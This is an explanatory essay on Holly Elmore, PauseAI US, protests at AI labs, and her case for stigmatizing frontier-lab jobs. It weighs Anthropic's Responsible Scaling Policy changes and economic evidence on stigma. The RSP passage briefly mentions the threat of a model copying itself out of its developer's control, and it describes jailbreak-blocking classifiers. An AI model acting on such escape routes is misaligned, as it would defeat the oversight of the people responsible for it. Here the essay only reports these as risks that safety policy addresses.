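# Holly Elmore, PauseAI and the case for stigmatizing work at frontier AI labs

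## Holly Elmore, PauseAI and the protests at lab offices

Holly Elmore, founder and executive director of the advocacy group PauseAI US, argues that people who fear a catastrophe from AI should stop admiring those who build the most powerful systems. She wants them to regard a job at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) as shameful, even if the job is in safety. Her main audience is the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, advocates and forum members who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and whose social circles overlap heavily with those of lab staff.

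Elmore came to AI fairly late, after a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard and work on wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. At Harvard she also organized for effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and from which much of the AI safety community came. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she began working on AI in April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. People in AI safety had long told her that the public would find the issue too strange, but polls that spring showed wide support for regulation and convinced her that they were wrong. When few of them shared her enthusiasm, she started organizing on her own.

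### What PauseAI asks for

PauseAI is two organizations. Joep Meindertsma founded the original, now called PauseAI Global, in Utrecht in May 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) in Fortune. The Dutch foundation behind it was founded in February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information* page. Elmore set up PauseAI US separately, with its own leadership. PauseAI Global has described the US group as one of the national organizations in its network, "each running their own campaigns".

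PauseAI and PauseAI US have similar policies. The proposal that PauseAI (2024) published that October called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The version from PauseAI (2025) refers instead to "the most powerful general AI systems". In both versions, the pause would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Individual countries could start at once, but PauseAI doubts that any of them would hold back for long while rivals continued, so it wants a global agreement. According to its recruiting notice *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, PauseAI US also wants a treaty, with federal and state safeguards in the meantime, and pursues these through grassroots pressure on lawmakers. Elmore herself calls for an indefinite global pause on anything more advanced than what already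 exists, though she told The Inside View that she would be very happy with a compromise that only slowed development.

These demands do not include shaming lab staff, and PauseAI Global has come out against it. The group has since cut ties with PauseAI US. Under the principle it invoked, the problem is what people at the labs do. Commenters on the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote that principle as "We do not attack their character."

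PauseAI US's position on stigma is less clear. The group has urged lab engineers to quit, but in early 2024 Elmore described pressure on employees as different from its general thrust, which was to reach ordinary people, and said it was perhaps just something she wanted her own community to do. One commenter in the LessWrong thread says she now presents her personal criticisms as the organization's views, but that report is second-hand. The safest reading is that stigma is Elmore's own cause, which she argues for while leading an organization whose stated aim is a treaty.

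### The first protests

PauseAI's list of past protests starts in May 2023, with one at Google DeepMind in London from the 19th and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on the 20th. The list gives only dates and places, not the turnout at OpenAI or the company's reaction.

Elmore's first protest took place outside Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September 2023. About 25 people objected to Meta's practice of releasing its language models for anyone to download, and the protest drew more press interest than she could easily handle. Her next was part of an international protest on 21 October, which *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised as taking place at seven locations in six countries. In a San Francisco park, protesters in orange shirts asked that the British government's coming AI summit stay focused on safety. Reporters were less interested, and Elmore guessed that they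 could follow a story about people protesting outside a company's office but had little use for a show of solidarity about a meeting in another country. She therefore went to protest at OpenAI.

### OpenAI, 12 February 2024

Elmore had planned a general protest about six weeks ahead. On 10 January, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the rules for customers of its public products. Biddle (2024) reported the change for The Intercept in *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*. News followed that the Pentagon would become a client.

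Elmore's protests have a "big ask", which is always to pause AI, and usually a "small ask", a narrower demand that gives reporters a timely reason to cover the protest. She told The Inside View that small asks felt "very performative", since she knew the company would refuse and she had never recruited anyone through one. But when a listener named Max proposed that OpenAI roll back its involvement with the Pentagon, she called it a great suggestion.

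Dozens of people gathered on the Monday evening as employees were leaving work, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Elmore organized the protest with Sam Kirchner of No AGI, a group that opposed artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can) even if it could be made safe. The two groups pleaded with engineers to quit. "Self governance is not enough for these companies," Elmore told the reporter, pointing out that OpenAI's board had tried and failed to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, three months earlier. The article includes no response from OpenAI.

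In the press release, Elmore mistakenly wrote "charter" where she meant OpenAI's usage policy. While drafting, she had quoted the charter, which sets out the company's mission, and then kept using the word. She made the same mistake in the Inside View interview. It made the accusation much more serious, because rewriting a company's founding commitments is worse than editing its terms for customers. She described the episode the next day in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (begun in 2022), her running thread on the EA Forum. When she noticed the error, she spent hours tracking down copies, added an asterisk acknowledging the correction, and told the protesters' group chat. The protest went ahead with the same small ask.

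Mikhail Samin, who had built a website calling for a moratorium on AI and brought his own sign to the protest, objected to the corrected announcement. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) accepted that the mistake about the charter was honest. But the announcement still described OpenAI as having dropped its language on military use and then started working with the Pentagon, without mentioning that the work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Customers still could not use OpenAI's models to develop weapons, and Samin argued that the old policy had never stopped OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the military. Three participants he talked to the next day were surprised to learn this, and he wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists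 had come to oppose military uses of AI. He had warned Elmore on 31 January that people without the context might misread her. He wanted the EA community to create a way to catch such messages before they were published.

Elmore at first took this as a charge of lying about the charter, and answered that PauseAI US was not an EA organization and would not submit to EA mechanisms. She conceded more under Samin's post. It had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved weapons, she wrote, because she knew the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the flyer. She said that if she had been thinking more clearly, she would have cut the language that painted OpenAI as hypocritical. She stood by the demand itself because she saw cybersecurity work as "a foot in the door" for the military. Throughout, she objected to the word "deceptive", which implies intent.

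Another commenter, who helps run LessWrong, raised the problem that organizers may count people who come out to pause AI as supporters of some other demand, in this case one about military contracts. A better press release would not have solved this problem.

Samin was right on the narrower question, and Elmore came close to saying so. VentureBeat repeated the omission, quoting the announcement without mentioning cybersecurity, although The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* did mention it. Whether Elmore meant to mislead anyone is a separate question. She knew beforehand that the work was cybersecurity, because Max had described it that way during the interview. But she says she misjudged how the omission would look to a stranger, which is a common mistake. Samin came to believe that she had understood his warning and kept the wording anyway,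 and he retitled his post to reflect that. They disagree about what their private messages show, and he published only parts of them.

### The missing mood

In a mid-2026 interview with Liron Shapira, a podcast host and a member of PauseAI US, Elmore said the protests supplied what she calls a "missing mood" (Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*). She means a feeling that anyone who sincerely held a belief would show, and whose absence makes other people doubt the belief. Researchers had warned for years that AI might end in disaster, but nobody was marching. Even a small crowd gave some answer to the onlooker's question, which she puts as "If this is so dangerous, how come no one's in the street?"

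The protests also connect with Elmore's case against lab jobs. In the Inside View interview, she asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives who went to the same parties and dated each other. She thought AI safety looked like that from outside, which left the public unable to tell how much danger its members believed in. A protest outside a lab at least made it clear who was on which side. She also wanted to reach employees. OpenAI staff had rallied to Altman after his firing with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and she planned to use it to remind them that they could leave or agitate from within.

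It's hard to say how much of this worked. Elmore told Shapira that the protests had been big news for their size, and that AI danger has since become a mainstream issue. But the polls that encouraged her came out in April 2023, months before she organized anything, and in 2024 she said this support wasn't really the movement's doing. Michaël Trazzi, who hosted the Inside View interview, also doubted the protests' effect, suggesting that even if hundreds of people stood outside OpenAI, the employees might still feel they were winning if everyone on Twitter made fun of the protesters.

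### Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

From early on, Elmore held PauseAI to a rule against disruption, though she did not think disruption was always wrong. She had a background in animal advocacy, believed that stunts by the animal rights group PETA had shifted opinion, and could imagine another organization doing the same for AI. But PauseAI was among the first groups in the field, and she wanted its conduct to be "unimpeachable".

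Kirchner and another PauseAI activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, who interviewed her after the April 2026 attack on Altman's home. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. The group announced a sit-in for 21 October of that year to block the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one organizer hoped that a small number of people could cause the company persistent trouble. On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic and began a hunger strike, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. He wanted AI development to end, and Futurism reported that his strike lasted 30 days. Stop AI says it removed both founders during 2025.

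In 2026 Trazzi became an organizer himself, with a group called Stop the AI Race. On 21 March its supporters protested at Anthropic's headquarters, then went on to OpenAI and xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters, while Trazzi claimed it was "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". Both may be true, since earlier protests were so small. On 11 July a second march went from OpenAI to Anthropic. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes its demand that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan took part because he admired this demand, and said he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

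Elmore spoke at one of the group's protests that year, but its demand differs somewhat from hers. It asks chief executives for a promise, whereas she had told The Inside View that she would trust only democratic government to stop AI progress. The group has since moved somewhat towards her position. For a later march, Trazzi, in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Other protests followed. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, covered one at a technology conference on 17 September, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes an October rally outside OpenAI, part of a nationwide protest that also called on Congress to regulate.

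There is little evidence of how the companies responded. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a few apparent employees coming and going, avoiding eye contact, during a 2026 protest against military AI outside OpenAI. Trazzi noted before the City Hall march that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both just called for governments to help set the pace of frontier AI. Those calls are closer to what protesters want than anything on offer in 2024, but no evidence links them to the protests, and no lab has paused.

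### To Washington

By the time of the interview with Shapira, Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington. She had founded PauseAI US expecting to spend much of its effort on protesting against the industry directly, but she was increasingly helping constituents talk to their representatives and talking to those representatives herself. In April 2026 she was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She reasons that the public already agrees with her, by margins she puts at 60 to 80 percent depending on the question, and that the remaining task is to make elected officials hear it.

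She also described the move as part of an exodus from "the tech insider world", and by then she had broken with EA over its closeness to the labs. The quarrel continued after the move, and much of the same interview is about named individuals who have joined frontier labs or who, in her view, make it easier for others to join.

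## Why Elmore says lab staff are not allies

Elmore makes her case against lab jobs in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), a four-paragraph post on the EA Forum, and in the longer replies she wrote beneath it that April. The post is mostly exhortation, and two minutes after publishing it she acknowledged that she had left out a lot of the evidence. Together with the replies, though, it contains an argument with four premises:

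1. Competition and investors set a lab's course, so one more safety hire does not change it.
2. The lab's pay, prestige and colleagues change the hire instead.
3. Lab jobs, and the hope of getting one, keep people from speaking about the danger.
4. The same people would do more good outside.

In 2016 Elmore still believed that, on balance, people worried about AI should try to get into OpenAI, which was small, presented itself as safety-minded and might still pick up the habits of its early staff. Labs could also pay for technical research that universities couldn't afford. She dates the change to the release of ChatGPT, after which the companies had a method that worked, a valuable product and a race to win. She thinks that by then EA employees had lost any power to get a lab to make a safe decision that was bad for business.

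Safety researchers still need access to the strongest models, which was part of the old case for joining a lab. Elmore told Shapira that these researchers now either work for the companies or depend on them for access. She considers this unacceptable and wants outside regulation to end it. A researcher who doubts that regulation will come soon could take the same fact as a reason to apply for a lab job.

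### Whether safety staff can change a lab

Elmore thinks one EA among a thousand employees can't influence a company that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. A commenter, calebp, replied with seven reasons to join a lab anyway, but added that the downsides might still outweigh them. Several of the reasons don't depend on influence over the company. An employee can do well-funded research, warn a government about what the company is doing, or donate their salary. Other reasons, such as steering a lab "during crunch time", do assume influence, and that assumption can be checked against past events at the labs.

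The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that links the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models have become. Elmore told Shapira that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who she says helped write the first version, had once argued to her that conditional commitments like this were the way forward. She said Anthropic had since dropped its commitments twice.

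Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The first, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some form of this commitment lasted until version 3.0 removed it on 24 February 2026.

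The October 2024 rewrite had kept the commitment but widened the exception to it. Originally, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under version 2.0, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also noted that the new policy dealt only with security, whereas the old one was meant to cover a model copying itself out of the company's control as well as outsiders stealing it.

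So "twice" is too strong. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause once and withdrew it once, and Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That also goes too far, because version 3.0 still commits the company to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But Elmore is right that Anthropic kept the commitment that mattered most to people who want a pause only until it expected that commitment to become burdensome.

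Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on this policy. He was the first chief executive of the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to help develop the idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) he writes that he had pushed for the revision for about a year. This counts against Elmore's first premise, since a safety-minded hire did change company policy. But it is also discouraging for people who joined labs hoping to make a pause more likely.

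Karnofsky also describes the clearest case of safety staff getting a lab to do something it would otherwise have skipped. Under the RSP, Anthropic needed strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) for models that might help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers therefore prioritized classifiers, programs that screen users' inputs and the model's replies. Colleagues in other departments, who had their own priorities, had to build the classifiers into the product and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models as well without something like the RSP, and Anthropic (2026) makes the same claim when announcing version 3.0. Both accounts come from inside the company, and Karnofsky is unsure that the result was worth all the effort. Still, the safeguards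 went live in May 2025 despite their drawbacks for the company.

The next level of safeguards would have been much more burdensome. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models against state-backed attackers in time without a pause, or something close to one, that might last years. Anthropic then dropped the commitment. These facts better fit a narrower version of Elmore's premise, that safety staff can change how a lab builds its models but so far have not been able to change whether it keeps building them.

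Version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports to make up for the lost promise, and Karnofsky welcomed the move towards outside review of them. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on the risks of AI automating research and development, and expected Anthropic to revise the published text afterwards. Williams and Freund value the reports for their openness, but note that the policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions. Elmore gives such work little credit. She told Shapira that information about a model can be almost worse than none if it isn't connected to any decision, because it gives the impression that somebody is handling the problem. Her complaint has some force here, since Anthropic could still release a model even if a Risk Report found the danger unacceptably high.

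### The "Anthropic defense"

Anthropic says it dropped its pause commitment because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore calls this sort of reasoning the "Anthropic Defense", after the Nuremberg defense of just following orders, and sums it up as "the counterfactual made me do it". Common forms are "but China" and "but the AI race". She complained to Shapira that people "get to construct the counterfactual to be whatever they want it to be".

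Elmore can't object to all counterfactual reasoning, since in her own post she promises lab staff "some positive counterfactual impact" if they quit. Anyone choosing between two jobs has to ask what would happen otherwise. An engineer is reasoning soundly if she can point to a safeguard that would not exist without her and has accounted for how much her work speeds up the company.

Appealing to what a rival would otherwise do is unreliable when nobody can check the claim, or when the person's own choice helps make it true. Both problems arise in an AI race. Each lab can name the others as its reason for not stopping, and each will be partly right, because the others are reasoning in the same way. The argument can also justify any act, however terrible, as long as a rival would do something slightly worse. This is what Elmore means when she writes that Anthropic accepts responsibility only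 for being "a tick above their worst competitor".

Such a defence is easier to trust if its proponents say when it would stop applying. An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists commitments that take effect if the company can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. But Karnofsky declines to name the companies near the frontier that he says would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so outsiders can't check the claim on which the rest of the defence depends. Williams and Freund make a complaint that is fairer than a comparison with Nuremberg and harder to answer. They largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, but ask why a company that blames collective action problems isn't pressing harder for regulation, as they think its own reasoning requires.

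### What a lab does to the people it hires

Elmore believes that labs influence their employees, rather than the reverse, and that employees are "frogboiled", or changed too gradually to notice. Another commenter, Jason, took no position on whether anyone should work at a lab, but drew from her post the general claims that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgment, and overestimate their influence on others compared with others' influence on them. He suspected that almost everyone thinks of themselves as a net influencer, though net influence across a whole group must be zero.

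Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supports Elmore's view from experience. In a June 2025 reply to her, he wrote that he had struggled with courage himself, especially at OpenAI. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing had a good chance of killing everyone. He added that peer pressure, money and status had strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected".

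Kokotajlo's testimony is good evidence that the pressure exists. It is weaker evidence for the claim in Elmore's title that readers *will* be corrupted, since he left and now talks openly about the pressure. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtime EA researcher, said that inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of the people he knew, and asked Elmore how it showed. Her post has no good answer. She writes there that nobody would choose a lab job for influence unless they had already been frogboiled. This makes taking the job proof of corruption, so no employee could count as evidence against her theory.

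Her account has also shifted. By June 2026, Elmore (2026) was writing that everyone she had called out had "made a conscious deal with the devil", which does not describe someone who has changed without noticing. Some people may change without noticing while others choose knowingly (by her account, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the reasons against joining Anthropic at length and then joined), but a warning about gradual influence would help only the first group.

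Karnofsky's case shows how hard it is to tell influence from sincere belief. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic's risk assessments, because finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, and he cited the pressure as one reason to change its policy. He also has a great deal of money at stake through his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and one commenter beneath *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that so few critics mentioned this. But METR's 2023 proposal, which he worked on before joining Anthropic, already let a company continue if its rivals did, so Anthropic may have hired someone who already agreed with it.

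Jason suggested some protections for people who join anyway. They could live well below their salary, keep enough friends outside the lab, plan how to check whether their views are drifting, and announce in advance what would make them leave. These seem sensible, and the last would at least let outsiders hold them to their word. But it works only if employees set their own red lines, because the company can change its commitments. Anyone who had adopted Anthropic's pause commitment as a personal red line needed a new one after the company dropped it in February 2026. One LessWrong commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the RSP as binding, and another said that people had made career decisions because of it, although Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics.

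### Who stays quiet

Elmore calls silence "the real harm". Some people stay quiet because they have signed non-disclosure agreements. Others, including people who have never worked for a lab, stay quiet because they hope a lab will hire them, need to cooperate with people who work at one, or trust friends who think well of Anthropic. Elmore told The Inside View in early 2024 that the companies had "captured the people who cared". She said that even the idea of safety had changed to suit the companies, so that cutting-edge safety work now meant building a more capable model and then testing it. Critics of other industries call this capture, meaning that people who are supposed to check an industry come to share its outlook.

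Lab staff have described some of the limits on what they can say. In a public discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that employees must avoid remarks that could embarrass the company if they want to keep permission to give interviews, and that communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. The researcher thought influence inside the company was worth these limits. But an Anthropic employee who does capabilities work (work that makes models more powerful) wrote in the same discussion that a global moratorium would be a substantial improvement, and that saying so within the company had few social consequences. Staff can evidently be more candid in a forum comment than on a podcast with a large audience.

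Cotton-Barratt granted that lab jobs might keep some people quiet but thought the pressure was worse for those who want jobs in AI policy. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who shares much of Elmore's disappointment, similarly reports that the policy professionals he meets are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. If so, people who leave a lab for a policy institute might not speak any more freely there.

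Cotton-Barratt also argued that lab work gives people expertise and a better platform. He thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less effect on public discussion if an unaffiliated group had written it. People who resign also get a platform, because the public pays attention to a warning from someone who has just left, though it may not learn much from the warning. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early 2026 with a public letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can't Hack It*, a hostile blog post, criticizes him with some justice for giving no specifics.

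Shapira proposed a compromise, saying he would feel less guilty about working for Anthropic if the company let him say on his public profile that he worked there but that somebody should stop it. He said that perhaps people like Carlsmith should set such a condition before accepting a job. Elmore's reply was much softer than her post. She said she wished people would do something like that.

### Who would replace them

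80,000 Hours, a career-advice group with roots in EA, has taken the opposite view of where such people do most good. In early 2024, a staff member answered a critic of the lab vacancies on its job board by saying that the group did not think technical safety research at labs was harmful on balance, and that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. The group's longer guidance urged enormous care before joining an organization that might be "a huge force for harm" and said that whether to join depended on the person and the role. The critic replied that people browsing the job board would never see this guidance. They would only see jobs "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and some of those jobs were in product engineering or IT support. This is a strong objection to how 80,000 Hours advertised the jobs, but it doesn't address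 the argument for safety research.

Elmore bases her own answer on her view that whether AI turns out safe will depend on how society judges AI development morally, because she expects the science won't be ready in time. She would rather rally the public than publish papers that she assumes have no effect on Google's strategy. Cotton-Barratt doubted that society could reach the consensus she wants without some larger change, such as near-agreement among scientists or widespread alarm at what AI does to everyday life. Lab research might help produce that scientific agreement. When Elmore pointed to nuclear nonproliferation treaties as proof that countries can coordinate, he replied that a pause would be harder to agree on than any of those treaties, though not impossible, because AI is also a hugely valuable commercial technology.

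The deepest disagreement in the thread is probably over Elmore's claim that "alignment is not tractable and coordination is." If she's right on both counts, a talented researcher is wasted at a lab. But if alignment is tractable, her advice would move people from work that might succeed into campaigning, which many of them aren't especially good at.

Jason asked what would happen if EAs left the labs en masse, and whether their replacements could make things worse. "I think almost nothing would change at the labs," Elmore answered. She added that the movement outside would become clearer and "less impotent". In 2024, she had similarly told The Inside View that safety staff leaving the labs would be no great loss.

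That answer addresses Jason's worry, but if the labs would carry on just as before without their safety staff, those staff can't be doing much to speed them up. "Henchman", Elmore's word for lab employees in the post, would then overstate what they contribute. Another commenter wondered why companies would pay such high salaries to people who weren't helping. Will Aldred suggested that Elmore meant only that they weren't making the company safer, and that they could still be helping it build profitable products. Perhaps so, but then their departure would hurt the company, at least until it found replacements, and "almost nothing" would be wrong.

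In her post, Elmore argues mainly from impact. She could argue instead that taking part in a reckless project is wrong even for someone the company could easily replace, and many people would agree. Her impact argument against safety staff depends on the harm they do outside the lab, by keeping quiet and by making the company look more responsible than it is. Nobody has measured that harm. She tells researchers to quit whether they never mention the danger or tell every interviewer that the labs should stop, though the harm must vary a good deal between the two.

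## How lowering the status of lab work is supposed to slow AI

Supporters of stigma have suggested several ways that making lab work shameful could indirectly slow the AI industry. Labs might run short of staff and money. Regulation might look moderate next to the demands of the industry's harshest critics. The public might find warnings about AI easier to believe if the people giving them stopped honouring those who build it.

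Elmore's fullest argument for public campaigning, posted on the EA Forum in 2023, is mostly that AI safety had put nearly all its effort into the inside game (seeking change from within an institution) and neglected the outside game (putting pressure on it from outside). She mentioned stigma only in passing, in an example about drunk driving. The detailed account of how stigma could halt AI research comes from the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy contest about how soon artificial general intelligence would arrive. Miller has since advocated stigma, but in that essay he only predicted a moral backlash and said he took no position on whether it would be good.

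### Fewer people and less money

Miller expected the backlash to begin with obvious harms, such as mass unemployment among lawyers and accountants, or murders by hacked drones. People would then see AI research as evil and its researchers as tainted. Friends, spouses and landlords would shun them. Miller thought many researchers would leave for gaming or cybersecurity, where they could earn good money without the stigma. He argued that AI researchers were used to admiration, unlike researchers in fields such as behaviour genetics, who had had decades to learn to cope with hostility.

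He argued that investors would likewise avoid AI, as some already avoid tobacco, and that disgust would spread from a lab to a parent company such as Google. Cloud providers, law firms and banks would drop their AI clients to protect themselves. Governments would then find it easier to ban the work. The ban would also be easier to enforce, because colleagues and neighbours who thought the work evil would report it.

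Slowing AI this way requires a much stronger stigma than Elmore can produce. Miller imagined AI researchers being about as reputable as sex offenders or arms dealers, in China as well as the United States. In her farewell to the EA Forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore announced that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for a lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them, but this penalizes only people who wanted her company. Even severe stigma may not be enough. As one EA Forum commenter pointed out, cybercrime needs skilled workers and flourishes despite its stigma.

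*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) provides some evidence about what milder disapproval does to a labour market. It compares Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016 with ratings of how immoral people considered various industries, including tobacco, weapons and lending. It controls for differences between workers, jobs and industries, and finds that hourly wages were 7.4 to 14.8 percent higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, depending on the industries included and who rated them.

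Some other feature of those industries might explain the higher pay, so the economists also set up small labour markets in a laboratory. Participants competed over 15 rounds for work as advisers. In one version, advisers had to dishonestly recommend an option that would cost a client money and reduce a donation for children's malaria treatment. In the other, they recommended a good option. Wages were persistently higher for the dishonest job, although the work was otherwise the same.

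Miller is right that disapproval makes workers scarcer, but an employer can respond by paying more, and labs already pay very well. A 15 percent premium would raise their costs but probably not make them stop. Facebook and the tobacco companies are still in business, although Schneider and colleagues mention that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of its users' data, and that tobacco companies have warned shareholders about recruitment.

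Investment seems to work similarly. The same paper cites research finding that shares in "sin" industries earn higher returns. One explanation is that some investors shun them, which lowers their price, though the risk of lawsuits may also contribute. Miller predicted that a few contrarians would buy AI stocks cheaply for this reason and warned that they could lose heavily if the stigma never faded, but the research on sin stocks suggests that contrarians have often done well.

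Elmore has also tried to change what lab staff expect to happen. She told Shapira that many of them see a choice between missing out and a chance at enormous wealth. She wants them to consider another outcome, in which the world stops AI in time and remembers them as "one of the greatest villains ever". This could deter someone who cares about their reputation and thinks a pause is likely, but it should have little effect on anyone who expects the labs to succeed.

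### Who leaves first

Stigma affects which employees stay as well as how many. Consider a hypothetical lab with 1,000 staff, 200 of them safety-minded. Those 200 read the same forums as Elmore and have friends who agree with her, while most of the other 800 have never heard of her. If stigma drives out half of the 200 and 5 percent of the 800, the lab loses 140 people, or 14 percent of its staff. Of the 860 who remain, 100 are safety-minded, so their share falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

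The 14 percent loss of staff makes the campaign look more effective than it is. If the safety-minded staff mostly do safety work, capabilities work has lost only one person in twenty, while safety work has lost half its people. The lab can also hire replacements, which would return it to full size. Even if a fifth of the 140 recruits were safety-minded, the safety-minded share of staff would recover only to about 13 percent, and stigma would probably make such recruits harder to find.

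Elmore would accept this result because she expects no real loss inside the lab, while the movement outside gains 100 people who are free to speak. Her critics think some of those 100 would have built a safeguard, objected to a reckless release or warned a government, and they doubt that 100 more campaigners would make up for that loss. Who is right depends on how much influence insiders have, which the arithmetic doesn't measure.

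The selection problem also depends on who feels the stigma. If disapproval drove out 14 percent of each group, the safety-minded share would stay at 20 percent. The problem is therefore worst for a campaign aimed at the AI safety community, like Elmore's, and could be milder under the general public backlash that Miller predicted. It might not disappear, because people with fewer scruples would presumably still be slower to leave.

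The laboratory markets give critics some support. Before the bidding, Schneider and colleagues measured how willing each participant was to lie for money at someone else's expense. The more willing participants were more likely to be hired, but only for immoral jobs. A second experiment fixed the number of jobs, so refusing one couldn't reduce the total, and let workers give up some money to make their work less harmful. Anyone who cared only about results had good reason to take the job and limit the damage, but the morally motivated participants still tended to stay away.

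Another result from that experiment is more encouraging for Elmore. People who took the immoral job chose to reduce its harm more often than people who took a comparable moral job chose to increase its benefit. So a workforce with fewer scruples won't necessarily behave worse in every respect, though the economists hadn't expected this result and could only suggest explanations for it.

### Making regulation look moderate

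Elmore's 2023 post relies mainly on the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. She had seen this work in animal advocacy. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, could welcome an investment by the meat producer Tyson in a clean-meat startup while another group, the Humane League, campaigned against Tyson. More radical activists were breaking into farms at night to film conditions. Such pressure gives a company an incentive to make a deal with the most reasonable advocates.

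She wanted the demand for a pause to do the same for AI, making licensing and monitoring look like compromises. Companies would have to show that their models were safe, instead of critics having to show that they were dangerous. She also thought outside pressure would strengthen insiders, such as evaluators who worried that a lab might refuse them access to its models.

Social scientists call this a radical flank effect, and they have disagreed about whether radicals help or harm the moderates in their movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about an activist group. The researchers independently varied whether its aims were moderate or radical and whether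 it held peaceful marches or used tactics such as damaging property and throwing stones at cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

Radical tactics by the first group made the second, moderate group more popular. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. The radicals themselves became less popular. Earlier research found the same pattern, sometimes called the activist's dilemma, in which tactics that attract attention put people off the group that uses them. Support for the wider cause did not fall in either experiment.

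In these experiments, radical aims alone did not increase support for the moderates. This is awkward for Elmore, because PauseAI US combines an ambitious demand with a strict rule against disruption. Stop AI, which blocks entrances, is closer to the kind of group that did increase support, and PauseAI US might be one of the moderates that gains. Nobody in the experiments shamed employees by name, so the study doesn't show whether onlookers would see that as a radical tactic or just as rudeness.

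Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, opponents can try to persuade the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. Elmore says this happened to her after the attack on Altman's home. She says a critic immediately blamed PauseAI's rhetoric and only later found that the suspect had posted in PauseAI Global's public chat server.

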